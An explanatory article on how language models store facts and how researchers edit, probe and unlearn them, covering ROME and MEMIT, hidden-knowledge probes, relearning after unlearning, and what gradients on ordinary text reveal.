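# Implicit knowledge in language models and what gradients on ordinary text reveal about it

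## How does a language model store facts, and how are they edited?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It learns facts in the process. For example, GPT-2 XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights (the network's adjustable numbers), continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", though nobody gave it a table of landmarks. A model's implicit knowledge is the factual information in its weights, whether or not that information appears in its ordinary answers.

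Facts go out of date and retraining a model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to change a single fact that a model states by making a small change to its weights, called an edit. But the same weights store many facts. An edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris may also change where it places other Seattle landmarks, and nobody has a list of the facts a model stores to check afterwards. *O-Edit* (Cai and Cao, 2024) assumes that ordinary text can show which facts a model already stores, so that an edit can avoid changing them. Its method uses the directions in which training on Wikipedia would push the weights.

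### Loss and gradient

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

A model that gives "Seattle" a probability of 27% has a loss of 1.31 on that token, using natural logarithms. At 8.5% the loss is 2.47, and at 100% it is zero. The loss on a passage is the average over its tokens.

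The gradient holds one number for each weight: how fast the loss on a text changes as that weight changes. A training step moves every weight a little way against its number,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g,$$

where $w$ stands for all the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for a small step size. Over very many such steps the probability of "Seattle" rises after sentences about the Space Needle, and no one has to mark which sentences carry facts. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, a survey, wrote that how and why models acquire or forget knowledge in this way still remained to be explored.

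A researcher can also compute the gradient without updating the weights. The gradient shows how a training step on that text would have changed them.

### Directions, projection and rank

We can plot a model with only two weights on graph paper, with one weight per axis. The model's current weights are a point, and any change to them is an arrow. For example, an edit might be an arrow that goes 3 small units right and 4 up, while the gradient on some text points straight right.

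The inner product of two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For the edit $(3,4)$ and the arrow $(1,0)$, which points right and has length one, it is $3\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 0 = 3$. Two arrows are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their inner product is zero. In editing, projection means removing the part of a weight change that lies along chosen directions. If the chosen direction is $(1,0)$, projection removes $(3,0)$ from the edit and leaves $(0,4)$.

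This helps because a small weight change $\Delta$ changes the loss on a text by roughly the inner product $g\cdot\Delta$. The arrow $(0,4)$ is orthogonal to the gradient, so to a first approximation it does not change the loss on that text. However, the edit loses whatever effect its rightward part had. The arithmetic is the same in real models, which have billions of axes.

Weights come in matrices, and a matrix turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. The simplest kind has rank one. It has the form $ab^T$: it takes the inner product of the input with $b$ and outputs $a$ scaled by the result, so an input orthogonal to $b$ produces nothing at all. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that add up to it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as such a sum,

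$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots,$$

in which the $u$'s are orthogonal to one another, so are the $v$'s, all of them have length one, and the singular values $\sigma$ run from largest to smallest. On the graph paper, a two-by-two matrix turns a circle of radius one into an ellipse, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are half its long axis and half its short one. Keeping the first $r$ terms gives the closest matrix of rank $r$. That is how an editor can cut a gradient with millions of entries down to a few main directions.

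### The feed-forward layer as a memory

The models in question are transformers. A transformer carries a vector for each token, the hidden state, up through a stack of layers, and every layer adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part works on each token by itself, with two matrices and a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them (no relation to the singular values):

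$$m = W\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,h),$$

where $h$ is the normalised hidden state and $m$ is what the layer adds.

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that these layers work as a memory. Each hidden unit responds to some pattern in the text, and its column in the second weight matrix favours tokens likely to come next. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) expresses the same view as a formula in which the layer's output, leaving out constant terms, is the sum of each unit's column multiplied by its activation.

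Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took the second matrix whole instead of unit by unit. The vector of activations $k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h)$ is the key, and $v = Wk$ is the value that the key selects. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 numbers and a value 1,600. Put all the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, the values likewise in $V$, and the layer's contents come down to

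$$WK = V.$$

If all the keys were orthogonal, one matrix could store every pair exactly. But a 6,400-dimensional space has room for only 6,400 mutually orthogonal keys, so the equation holds only approximately. Meng and colleagues assume that training finds the $W$ with the smallest squared error, although GPT-2 XL was not trained on that objective.

To find where a fact enters the computation, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on each of 1,000 statements that it completes correctly. The first run was normal, and in the second they added random noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. In the third they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the normal run. Restoring the state at the last token of the name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. When they restored only the feed-forward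 outputs at that token, ten neighbouring layers at a time, the average recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

On this account, the early layers combine the tokens of "Space Needle" into the hidden state at the name's last token. In the middle layers, the feed-forward matrices map keys computed from that state to values that encode properties of the tower, including its city. Attention in the later layers then copies the property needed to complete the prompt to the final token, where "Seattle" becomes the model's top prediction.

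Not every fact follows this pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also reports surprising differences between locating facts with causal tests and editing them, so these tests are better evidence about how a model recalls a fact than about the best place to edit it.

### ROME and MEMIT

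The same 2022 paper introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the second matrix of a single feed-forward layer. The new matrix $\hat W$ has to store the new pair exactly and the old pairs as well as it still can:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

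Here $W$ is the old matrix and $k_*$ is the subject's key, which the editor computes by running the name through the model after various short random openings and averaging the results. The vector $v_*$ is the desired output. The editor finds it by adjusting $v_*$ through gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen, until the model answers "Paris". A penalty on changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a" helps the model keep treating the Space Needle as a tower. The term $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the desired output and the current one.

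The remaining term, $C$, is the key covariance, the average of $kk^T$ over keys sampled from text. It records which key directions are common, and its inverse shrinks those directions. Suppose keys have two coordinates, the first typically around 10 in size and the second around 1, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new key is $(1,1)$. Without $C$, the edit would change the output for a common key $(10,0)$ by 5 times the gap. With $C$, it changes that output by about a tenth of the gap, because the edit now depends mainly on the part of the subject's key that is rare in ordinary text.

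In principle, $C$ should be computed from the keys that occurred at the layer during training, but no one has those. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys of Wikipedia text, using every token in the sampled articles and not just names. Editing methods therefore used generic text, meaning ordinary text not chosen for any particular fact, before anyone used its gradients. The text supplied only a set of typical keys, which can be computed with a forward pass and no loss. Whether Wikipedia is the right text for this purpose is disputed.

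MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts at once. It replaces the hard condition with a second squared error, so that old and new pairs compete:

$$\Delta = (V_E - WK_E)\,K_E^T\,(\lambda C + K_E K_E^T)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_E$ and $V_E$ are the keys and target values of the edits, $\Delta$ is the change to $W$, and $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets the weight of the old pairs. MEMIT also spreads the edits over several layers, six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats both methods as versions of one objective, preservation plus memorization, in which ROME fits the new pair exactly and MEMIT fits it approximately. For one edit in one layer, with the same $k_*$ and $v_*$, the two formulas change $W$ in the same direction, but MEMIT's change is $s/(s+\lambda)$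 times as large as ROME's, where $s = k_*^TC^{-1}k_*$. Raising $\lambda$ therefore preserves more of the model's old behaviour but makes fewer edits succeed, as Meng and colleagues measured.

Estimating $C$ can be the slowest part of editing. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, report that MEMIT originally sampled about 44 million keys per layer, which takes 36 hours on one GPU for GPT-J. (The MEMIT paper gives 100,000 "samples" of Wikipedia text, which agrees with this count if each sample is a passage of about 440 tokens.) Gupta, Lu and colleagues found that ten keys per key dimension, less than 0.4% of the 44 million, worked nearly as well. They tested single edits and batches but left sequential editing, where edits are made one after another in the same model, to later work.

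### Testing an edit

Two test sets are common in work on fact editing. CounterFact, which was introduced with ROME, has 21,919 records, each with a false fact to edit into the model. The facts are false so that an edit cannot succeed just because the model already gave the fact a high probability. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering set that uses true facts.

| | CounterFact | ZsRE |
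|---|---|---|
| Requested edit | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in": Glasgow (in truth Ankara) | "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?": 1958 |
| Rephrasing | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" |
| Should not change | "Agricultural Bank is headquartered in": Ankara | "When did the wave hill walk off end": 16 August 1975 |

Three measures go with them. Reliability is the share of edit prompts to which the edited model gives the new answer. Generality is the same share for rephrasings. Locality is the share of unrelated test prompts whose answers the edit leaves unchanged. Cai and Cao write the last one, for $T$ edits, as

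$$\text{Loc} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[f_T(x^t_{\text{loc}}) = f_0(x^t_{\text{loc}})\big],$$

where $f_0$ is the original model, $f_T$ the model after all the edits, $x^t_{\text{loc}}$ the unrelated prompt that goes with edit $t$, and $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the two answers match. A wrong answer that stays the same wrong answer counts as a success.

The neighbourhood score in the ROME and MEMIT papers is the share of related prompts on which the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the edit's new one. Writers often use it for the same purpose as locality, but the two measures are not comparable, because an unedited model has a locality of 100% by definition, while unedited GPT-J has a neighbourhood score of 83.5%.

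The choice of unrelated prompts also affects how well a test detects damage from an edit. CounterFact uses prompts about subjects that share the old answer, such as other institutions in Ankara, because their keys probably lie close to the edited one, while ZsRE uses random prompts. On ZsRE, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing and between 23% and 25% after every method Meng and colleagues tried, including methods that clearly caused damage on CounterFact. They concluded that the ZsRE figure is a poor measure of harm.

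When ROME made one CounterFact edit at a time in GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old in 100% of cases and in 96.4% of rephrasings, while the neighbourhood score fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. Ordinary training on the new statement also reached 100%, but it lowered the neighbourhood score to 40.4%. For 10,000 edits in GPT-J, Meng and colleagues report that MEMIT scored 98.9% on the edited statements, 88.6% on rephrasings and 73.7% on the neighbourhood measure. ROME, which has to make its edits one after another, fell to about 50% on all three.

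None of these tests includes a prompt whose wording, such as a negation, makes the new answer wrong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added such prompts. For example, after a CounterFact edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The researchers tested nine editing methods on four datasets, and all nine failed badly on such negations. They argue that an edit ties a name to a word and largely bypasses the words in between. ROME's mechanics make that plausible. The edit acts at the last token of the name, where the state of a transformer of this kind does not depend on whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edited layer therefore adds the same value in both cases, and only later layers could distinguish them.

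## In what sense can a model know something it does not say?

A model can answer a question wrongly because its weights lack the fact or because it fails to produce a fact they hold. For example, when asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, gives "BMW" a probability of 76%. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The answer alone does not show whether the model has stored who makes the bus.

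Researchers have four main tests for facts that a model stores but does not state. They can change the prompt or sample many answers and see if the right one appears. They can check whether the right answer ranks high among the model's other candidates for the next token. They can train a small classifier on the model's internal states and see if it picks out right answers better than the model's outputs do. They can also train the model briefly on other material and see if a fact it had lost comes back. These tests measure different things, so a fact can pass one and fail another.

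### Changing the prompt

The simplest test is to ask for the same fact in another way. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They say a model encodes a fact if it can produce the answer in a context like its training data. To test this, they show it the article up to the point where the answer appears, and count the fact as encoded if the model can either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They say a model knows the fact only if it also correctly answers all four questions asked without the article, two in the article's direction and two in reverse. For example, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

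The strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer at once and 11–12% when they could reason first. The researchers conclude that failure to recall facts now causes more of these models' factual errors than failure to store them.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because encoding a fact requires only one success out of two, while knowing it requires four out of four. Suppose a model passed each task independently with a probability of 80%. It would encode 96% of the facts and know 41%. At 70%, it would encode 91% and know 24%. The same arithmetic could partly explain the finding that Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower on encoding and 21 points lower on recall for rare facts than for popular ones.

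Other results in the study are harder to explain this way. Most models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but reverse questions were no harder when the models could choose from four listed answers. In models built for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they did not encode. So the test with the article does seem to separate stored facts from missing ones.

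Small models still run out of storage. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither encoded nor knew fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) gives a limit for facts that follow no pattern. A fact with $K$ equally likely answers takes $\log_2 K$ bits to store, so 1,024 possible answers take 10 bits. A model with fewer bits per fact must get some facts wrong, even if it saw all of them in training. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the models in the editing experiments above, are also small, so their errors are more likely than GPT-5's to come from a lack of storage.

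A prompt can also give away part of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplied models with only the first token of the right answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with multi-token answers, while random or incorrect first tokens did not help. But the right first token rules out most wrong answers, so some of these corrections may be good guesses.

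The same problem affects a test on edited models. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer in front of the prompt. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, returned to the old answer in 55% of cases after ROME edits and in 53% after MEMIT edits, though both methods had scored 100% on prompts without the summary. These rates are weak evidence of how often edits fail in general, because the summary names the old answer and Xie and colleagues built their test set from cases that showed the effect. They also traced the old answer to particular attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) in the later layers. ROME and MEMIT do not change those heads, so the old fact may well survive there.

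Drawing more samples tests for unstated knowledge without adding information to the prompt. It works best when there are many possible answers, since a model that guesses at a yes-or-no question will soon get it right. Sampling can also miss knowledge that a change to the prompt brings out. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), emphasising certain words in the prompt recovered about twice as much supposedly forgotten knowledge as sampling did.

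### Ranking among the candidates

A model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary but outputs only one. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for "submerged" knowledge in the tokens that are not output. In one example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state, but "Olympia" also has a high probability. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the $k$ most probable tokens. On questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B's most probable token was right 17.2% of the time, and the right answer was among its five most probable tokens 57.9% of the time.

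A hit in the top five is weak evidence that the model knows the answer, because a model can get one by knowing only what kind of answer fits. A model that knows only the largest cities in Washington state might well list Olympia among five candidates. The matching rule is also loose, since a token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. If the answer is "New York", the token "New" counts, even if the model would have continued with "Orleans".

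The study's other results give further reason for caution. Tao and colleagues tried to recover hidden answers by blocking tokens such as "unsure". More than half of Llama 3 8B's responses on DBpedia were "unsure", empty or otherwise uninformative, which left room for a large gain. But accuracy rose only from 9.8% to 13.6% on the most common subjects and from 5.1% to 7.6% on the rarest. Llama 3 70B gained more, from 11.2% to 23.0% on the most common subjects.

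A larger model can also score lower on this measure. On questions about popular books, Llama 3 8B had a hit among its first 100 tokens in 67.8% of cases, while Llama 3 70B had one in only 44.2%. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models do not necessarily remember more. The result could also mean that Hits@k depends heavily on how a model tends to begin its answers.

### Scores from internal states

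Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set a stricter condition. On their definition, a model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks right answers above plausible wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be some way of scoring answers with the model. Then

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

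A value of 1 means every right answer outranks every wrong one. The definition lets the researchers compare different scores on the same answers. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its hidden states. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which an internal score outperforms every external one.

They tested about 1,700 questions on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions ask for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, all of which are hard to guess. For each question they drew 1,000 answers from the model. The correct answer did not come up for 64% of questions, so they added it from the database. A separate language model marked each answer right or wrong, and people checked a sample of its marks.

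One external score is the probability that the model generates the answer, with or without an adjustment for length. Another is the probability that the model picks "correct" when a prompt asks it to judge the answer. The internal score comes from a probe, a linear classifier that takes the hidden state after the question and answer and estimates whether the answer is right. Gemma's scores for the Volvo question show how the method works:

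| Candidate answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

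The probe gets every pair right, so by this definition Gemma knows the answer perfectly. But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, and it separates "Volvo" from "BMW Group" by only 0.015. The definition requires only that the candidates be ranked correctly, not confidence in the right one.

The probe beat the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Among the external scores, asking the model to judge an answer always worked best. The probe's average relative advantage was 40%, equivalent to scoring 0.70 against 0.50, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

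For 7.2% of questions, the model knew the answer perfectly by this measure, meaning that the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, yet none of the 1,000 samples was right and the correct answer had a generation probability below 1%. The probe is limited in practice because it can't select a correct answer that was not sampled. Using it to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% (for the model's ordinary answer) to 23.7%. When the correct answer was added to the samples, accuracy reached 32.0%.

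### Does a probe find knowledge or learn it?

A probe learns from examples, so it might learn the answers itself. If it were trained on the pair "Volvo B58" and "Volvo Buses", its success on that pair would show nothing about Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed test questions from the training data. For marriages, where one fact answers two questions, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a question in one set was an answer in the other. Their probe is only a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and halving its training set from 2,000 to 1,000 questions made little difference. Such a probe has no way to learn who makes the B58 from examples about other products.

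The probe might still learn something that often accompanies the truth, such as how likely the model is to generate an answer, or it might detect whether the model is familiar with the topic. To reduce these risks, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on questions that the model answers correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one the model also produced. Because $K$ compares answers to the same question, a general sign of uncertainty about the question cannot improve the score. The researchers did not check whether these risks would have affected the results.

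The probe may also have relied on how the answers were worded. The wrong answers in its training came from sampling with extra randomness, which can produce odd wording, while the correct answers added in the test came from a database. If the probe had partly learned to prefer tidy names, it would have done well partly because of the wording rather than the correctness of the answers. This concern applies less to the rise from 21.2% to 23.7%, since all those candidates came from the model, but that effect is also much smaller.

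The comparison with the model's outputs is harder to defend. Knowledge is hidden, by definition, only if every external score misses it, and the study reports three such scores, with one wording per question. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores used none. A better prompt might close part of the gap. Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that appears to be available only from internal states. If so, the facts are still in the weights, and the 40% measures how much certain prompts miss.

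Probes can also miss knowledge that a model has. A probe reads the states that a particular text produces, and a fact can be in the weights without showing up in those states. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites an example from unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen content while leaving other abilities intact. Probes found little of the targeted content in one group of unlearned models, but other researchers could still get the models to state it.

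### Bringing facts back by training

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning deletes facts or only makes them harder to reach. They chose facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. If the model recalls the others, it cannot have learned them from the retraining, so they must have stayed in the weights.

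Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. For facts from the model's original training, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. The inference depends on the facts being independent, and Deeb and Roger could be sure of that only for a set of random birthdays they had made up. A model that had never seen the birthdays was retrained on some of them and got at most 31.2% of the rest right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices.

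The birthdays, which the model had learned in a short additional training run, also gave weaker results. After two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, which is little better than guessing. Only the third method combined high recovery with a firm guarantee of independence. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in such a short run are easier to erase. In another experiment, they stored birthdays in the first half of the layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the model. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

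Retraining can restore facts that a model was meant to forget, even when the new data contains none of them. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), ordinary training on instructions restored a model's memory of news articles that were almost certainly not in the new data. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a likely reason. When the researchers put internal activations from before unlearning back into the model, they largely restored its old answers. They conclude that this kind of unlearning changes how the model retrieves knowledge.

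Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, examined which new text has this effect. Their model had learned facts about 200 invented authors and was then put through an unlearning procedure for ten of them. They trained it further on either other facts about those ten authors or questions about different authors that had the same form as the forgotten ones ("What is the full name of the author born in…"). The questions of the same form brought back more of the forgotten names with every unlearning method they tried. A failed recovery is therefore poor evidence that a fact is gone, because other text might have restored it.

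Yoon and colleagues also found that training on questions of the same form moved the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten facts. The gradient might therefore serve as a further test, without training the model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar pattern at the level of single neurons. When the researchers erased one item and then trained the network on unrelated ones, the weights moved almost entirely along the line of the erasure. Random drift would not do this, so the later training seems to have undone the erasure.

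However, a returning fact is evidence of storage only if a model that never had the fact would not have gained it from the same later training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses the proper control, although it studies networks trained to store tables of facts, not language models. The researchers retrain a network from the start without the facts, give it the same later training, and compare it with the network that had learned them. For a large language model, this would mean repeating the original training, unless the facts are invented, like the birthdays Deeb and Roger made up, and the original model has never seen them.

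### When is "belief" the right word?

All the tests above measure a model against the truth. Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, and *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) applies that definition to language models, using the model's confidence to measure belief. Under any such definition, a person can believe a falsehood but not know it. In model editing, locality counts an unchanged wrong answer as a success, so it measures whether the model's stored opinions have stayed the same. "Belief" describes those opinions better than "knowledge".

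But a stored association is not automatically a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for an internal representation. It should be accurate, at least on subjects where the model has had a chance to learn the truth. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation are not both represented as true. It should be uniform, with the same kind of representation working across different subjects. The model should also use it to produce its behaviour.

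The probe in *Inside-Out* does well on accuracy. One probe served all four kinds of question, which is some evidence of uniformity, though only within a narrow range. Gekhman and colleagues did not test coherence, and they name the lack of checks on related facts as a limitation. For example, a model that knows Paris is the capital of France should also know that Paris is in France.

The most difficult standard for hidden knowledge requires that the model use the information. The probe ranks Volvo Buses first, but Gemma answers "BMW" about three times in four and almost never "Volvo Buses", so the information seems to have little influence on that answer. It may influence others, since Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.980 when asked to judge it. A probe's accuracy alone cannot show that the model uses the information. To show that, a researcher would have to change the representation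 and see whether the model's answers change with it.

Edits often fail to make a model's answers consistent. The edited models that Liu and colleagues tested tended to give the new answer even after the word "not". Such an edit changes what the model says without giving it anything that should count as a new belief.

Some sceptics reject the word "know" for language models altogether. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses two of their arguments. One is that apparently intelligent behaviour often breaks down when the task changes slightly. The other is that the way these models come to produce text explains their behaviour without assuming they have minds. The paper replies that both arguments tend to assume their conclusions. People's beliefs are also patchy, and an account of how a system learned does not settle whether it now has beliefs. The paper's case is stronger for belief than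 for conscious experience, because on some philosophical accounts a belief is only a state that plays a certain role in behaviour.

On such an account, the question is partly empirical. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether descriptions of a model's beliefs predict what it does. They predict the behaviour of highly capable models well but are not necessarily useful for early ones. The researchers add that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything. The result about early models complicates work on editing, because much of the evidence in that work comes from models such as GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For those models, it is safest to use "belief" as shorthand for an answer that the model gives consistently across different wordings of a question.

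## What does a gradient on ordinary text say about what a model knows?

Testing a model with prompts, probes or retraining requires a list of facts, whereas computing a gradient requires only a passage of text. For each weight matrix, the gradient combines the matrix's inputs on that passage with the model's prediction errors. Neither the inputs nor the errors directly record what the model knows, and a fact that the model has learned thoroughly contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

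### The gradient of one matrix

Let $W$ be the second matrix of a feed-forward layer. At each token it turns a key $k$ into an output $m = Wk$, so output number $i$ is $m_i = \sum_j W_{ij}k_j$. If the weight $W_{ij}$ rises by a small amount $\epsilon$, then $m_i$ rises by $\epsilon k_j$, and the layer's other outputs at that token stay the same. Let $\delta_i$ be how fast the loss changes as $m_i$ changes. The loss then changes by $\epsilon\,\delta_i k_j$, which means

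$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i k_j .$$

The vector $\delta$ is the error signal. Each of the $n$ tokens in a passage has its own key and its own error signal, but they all pass through the same matrix. The gradient for the passage is therefore a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \delta_t k_t^T .$$

An ordinary forward pass produces the keys. A backward pass produces the error signals by applying the chain rule from the loss down through the layers. In GPT-2 XL, $W$ has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, or about 10 million. But for a ten-token prompt, ten pairs of vectors with only 80,000 numbers in total determine its whole gradient.

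The effect of a training step shows what each side of the product means. The step subtracts $\eta\,\delta_t k_t^T$ from $W$ for each token. If the layer later receives a key $k'$, that change shifts its output by

$$-\eta\,(k_t\cdot k')\,\delta_t .$$

The old key determines which later inputs the step affects, and the error signal determines how their outputs change. ROME's edit has the same form, but it replaces the plain key with $C^{-1}k_*$ and the error signal with the output change needed to store the new fact.

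The error signal at a token also reflects predictions later in the text. In "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", attention carries information from the name to the later tokens. If the model gives "Seattle" too low a probability, part of the error travels back through the same attention connections to the end of "Space Needle". A gradient on ordinary text can therefore reach the position where a model looks up a fact, even though the loss arises several words later.

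### Reading an error signal as words

The backward pass starts from the model's scores for the next token. The model has a score $z_j$ for each token $j$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$. If the text continues with token $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} p_j - 1 & \text{if } j = y,\\ p_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

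For example, suppose a text reads "Lionel Messi plays for Paris", and after "for" the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1 and "Barcelona" 0.6. The error is −0.9 for "Paris", +0.6 for "Barcelona" and +0.3 for all other tokens together.

The model also has an output vector for each token, and it computes the token's score by comparing this vector with the final hidden state. The backward pass adds up the output vectors, each weighted by its token's error. Ignoring normalisation, the sum here is −0.9 times the "Paris" vector plus 0.6 times the "Barcelona" vector, plus small amounts of the others. Because every layer adds its output to the same hidden state, this sum reaches every feed-forward layer at the last token, along with other terms that pass through the layers above. Training subtracts the gradient, so it pushes the feed-forward layers' outputs towards "Paris" and away from "Barcelona".

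Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) used this in *Backward Lens* to translate gradients into words. They adapted the logit lens, which applies a model's final decoding step to a hidden state from partway through the model and lists the tokens with the highest probabilities. They applied the same step to the error signals of $W$, but looked at the tokens with the lowest probabilities because training subtracts these signals. For the layer's first matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, they decoded the inputs, since the error signals there have the wrong number of coordinates for that step.

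They illustrate the method with an edit that makes a model answer "Paris" after "Lionel Messi plays for". In the layer they show, the input to $W_{\text{in}}$ decodes to "team", and the gradient of $W$ points towards "Paris". They call the mechanism "imprint and shift". The training step adds copies of the input to $W_{\text{in}}$ or subtracts them from it, which changes how strongly the layer's hidden units respond to similar inputs. It also shifts $W$'s output for those inputs towards the new answer.

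Katz and colleagues tested this on 100 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. The rank of the gradient equalled the number of tokens in the prompt in more than 98.5% of cases. The exception was the last layer, where the rank was one because only the prompt's last token had a loss there. When they edited the smallest GPT-2 model to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the error signals in most layers decoded to "Paris" or related words such as "Macron", though early layers were harder to read.

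The largest error signals in GPT-2 XL occurred at the subject's name in the early layers and at the prompt's last token around the second quarter of the layers. Most other tokens contributed almost nothing. Causal tests by Meng and colleagues also found that the subject's name was important, but the feed-forward layers with the strongest effect were later in the model.

Katz and colleagues also used their interpretation of the gradient to edit the model without a backward pass. They added the product of the last token's key and the target word's output vector to $W$. On 1,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, this was about as good as ROME and MEMIT at producing the new answer, but worse than ROME on rephrasings and at leaving other facts unchanged. The direction they identified in the gradient therefore changes the model's answer. However, they warn that this kind of test can mistake making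 a word more likely for changing a fact.

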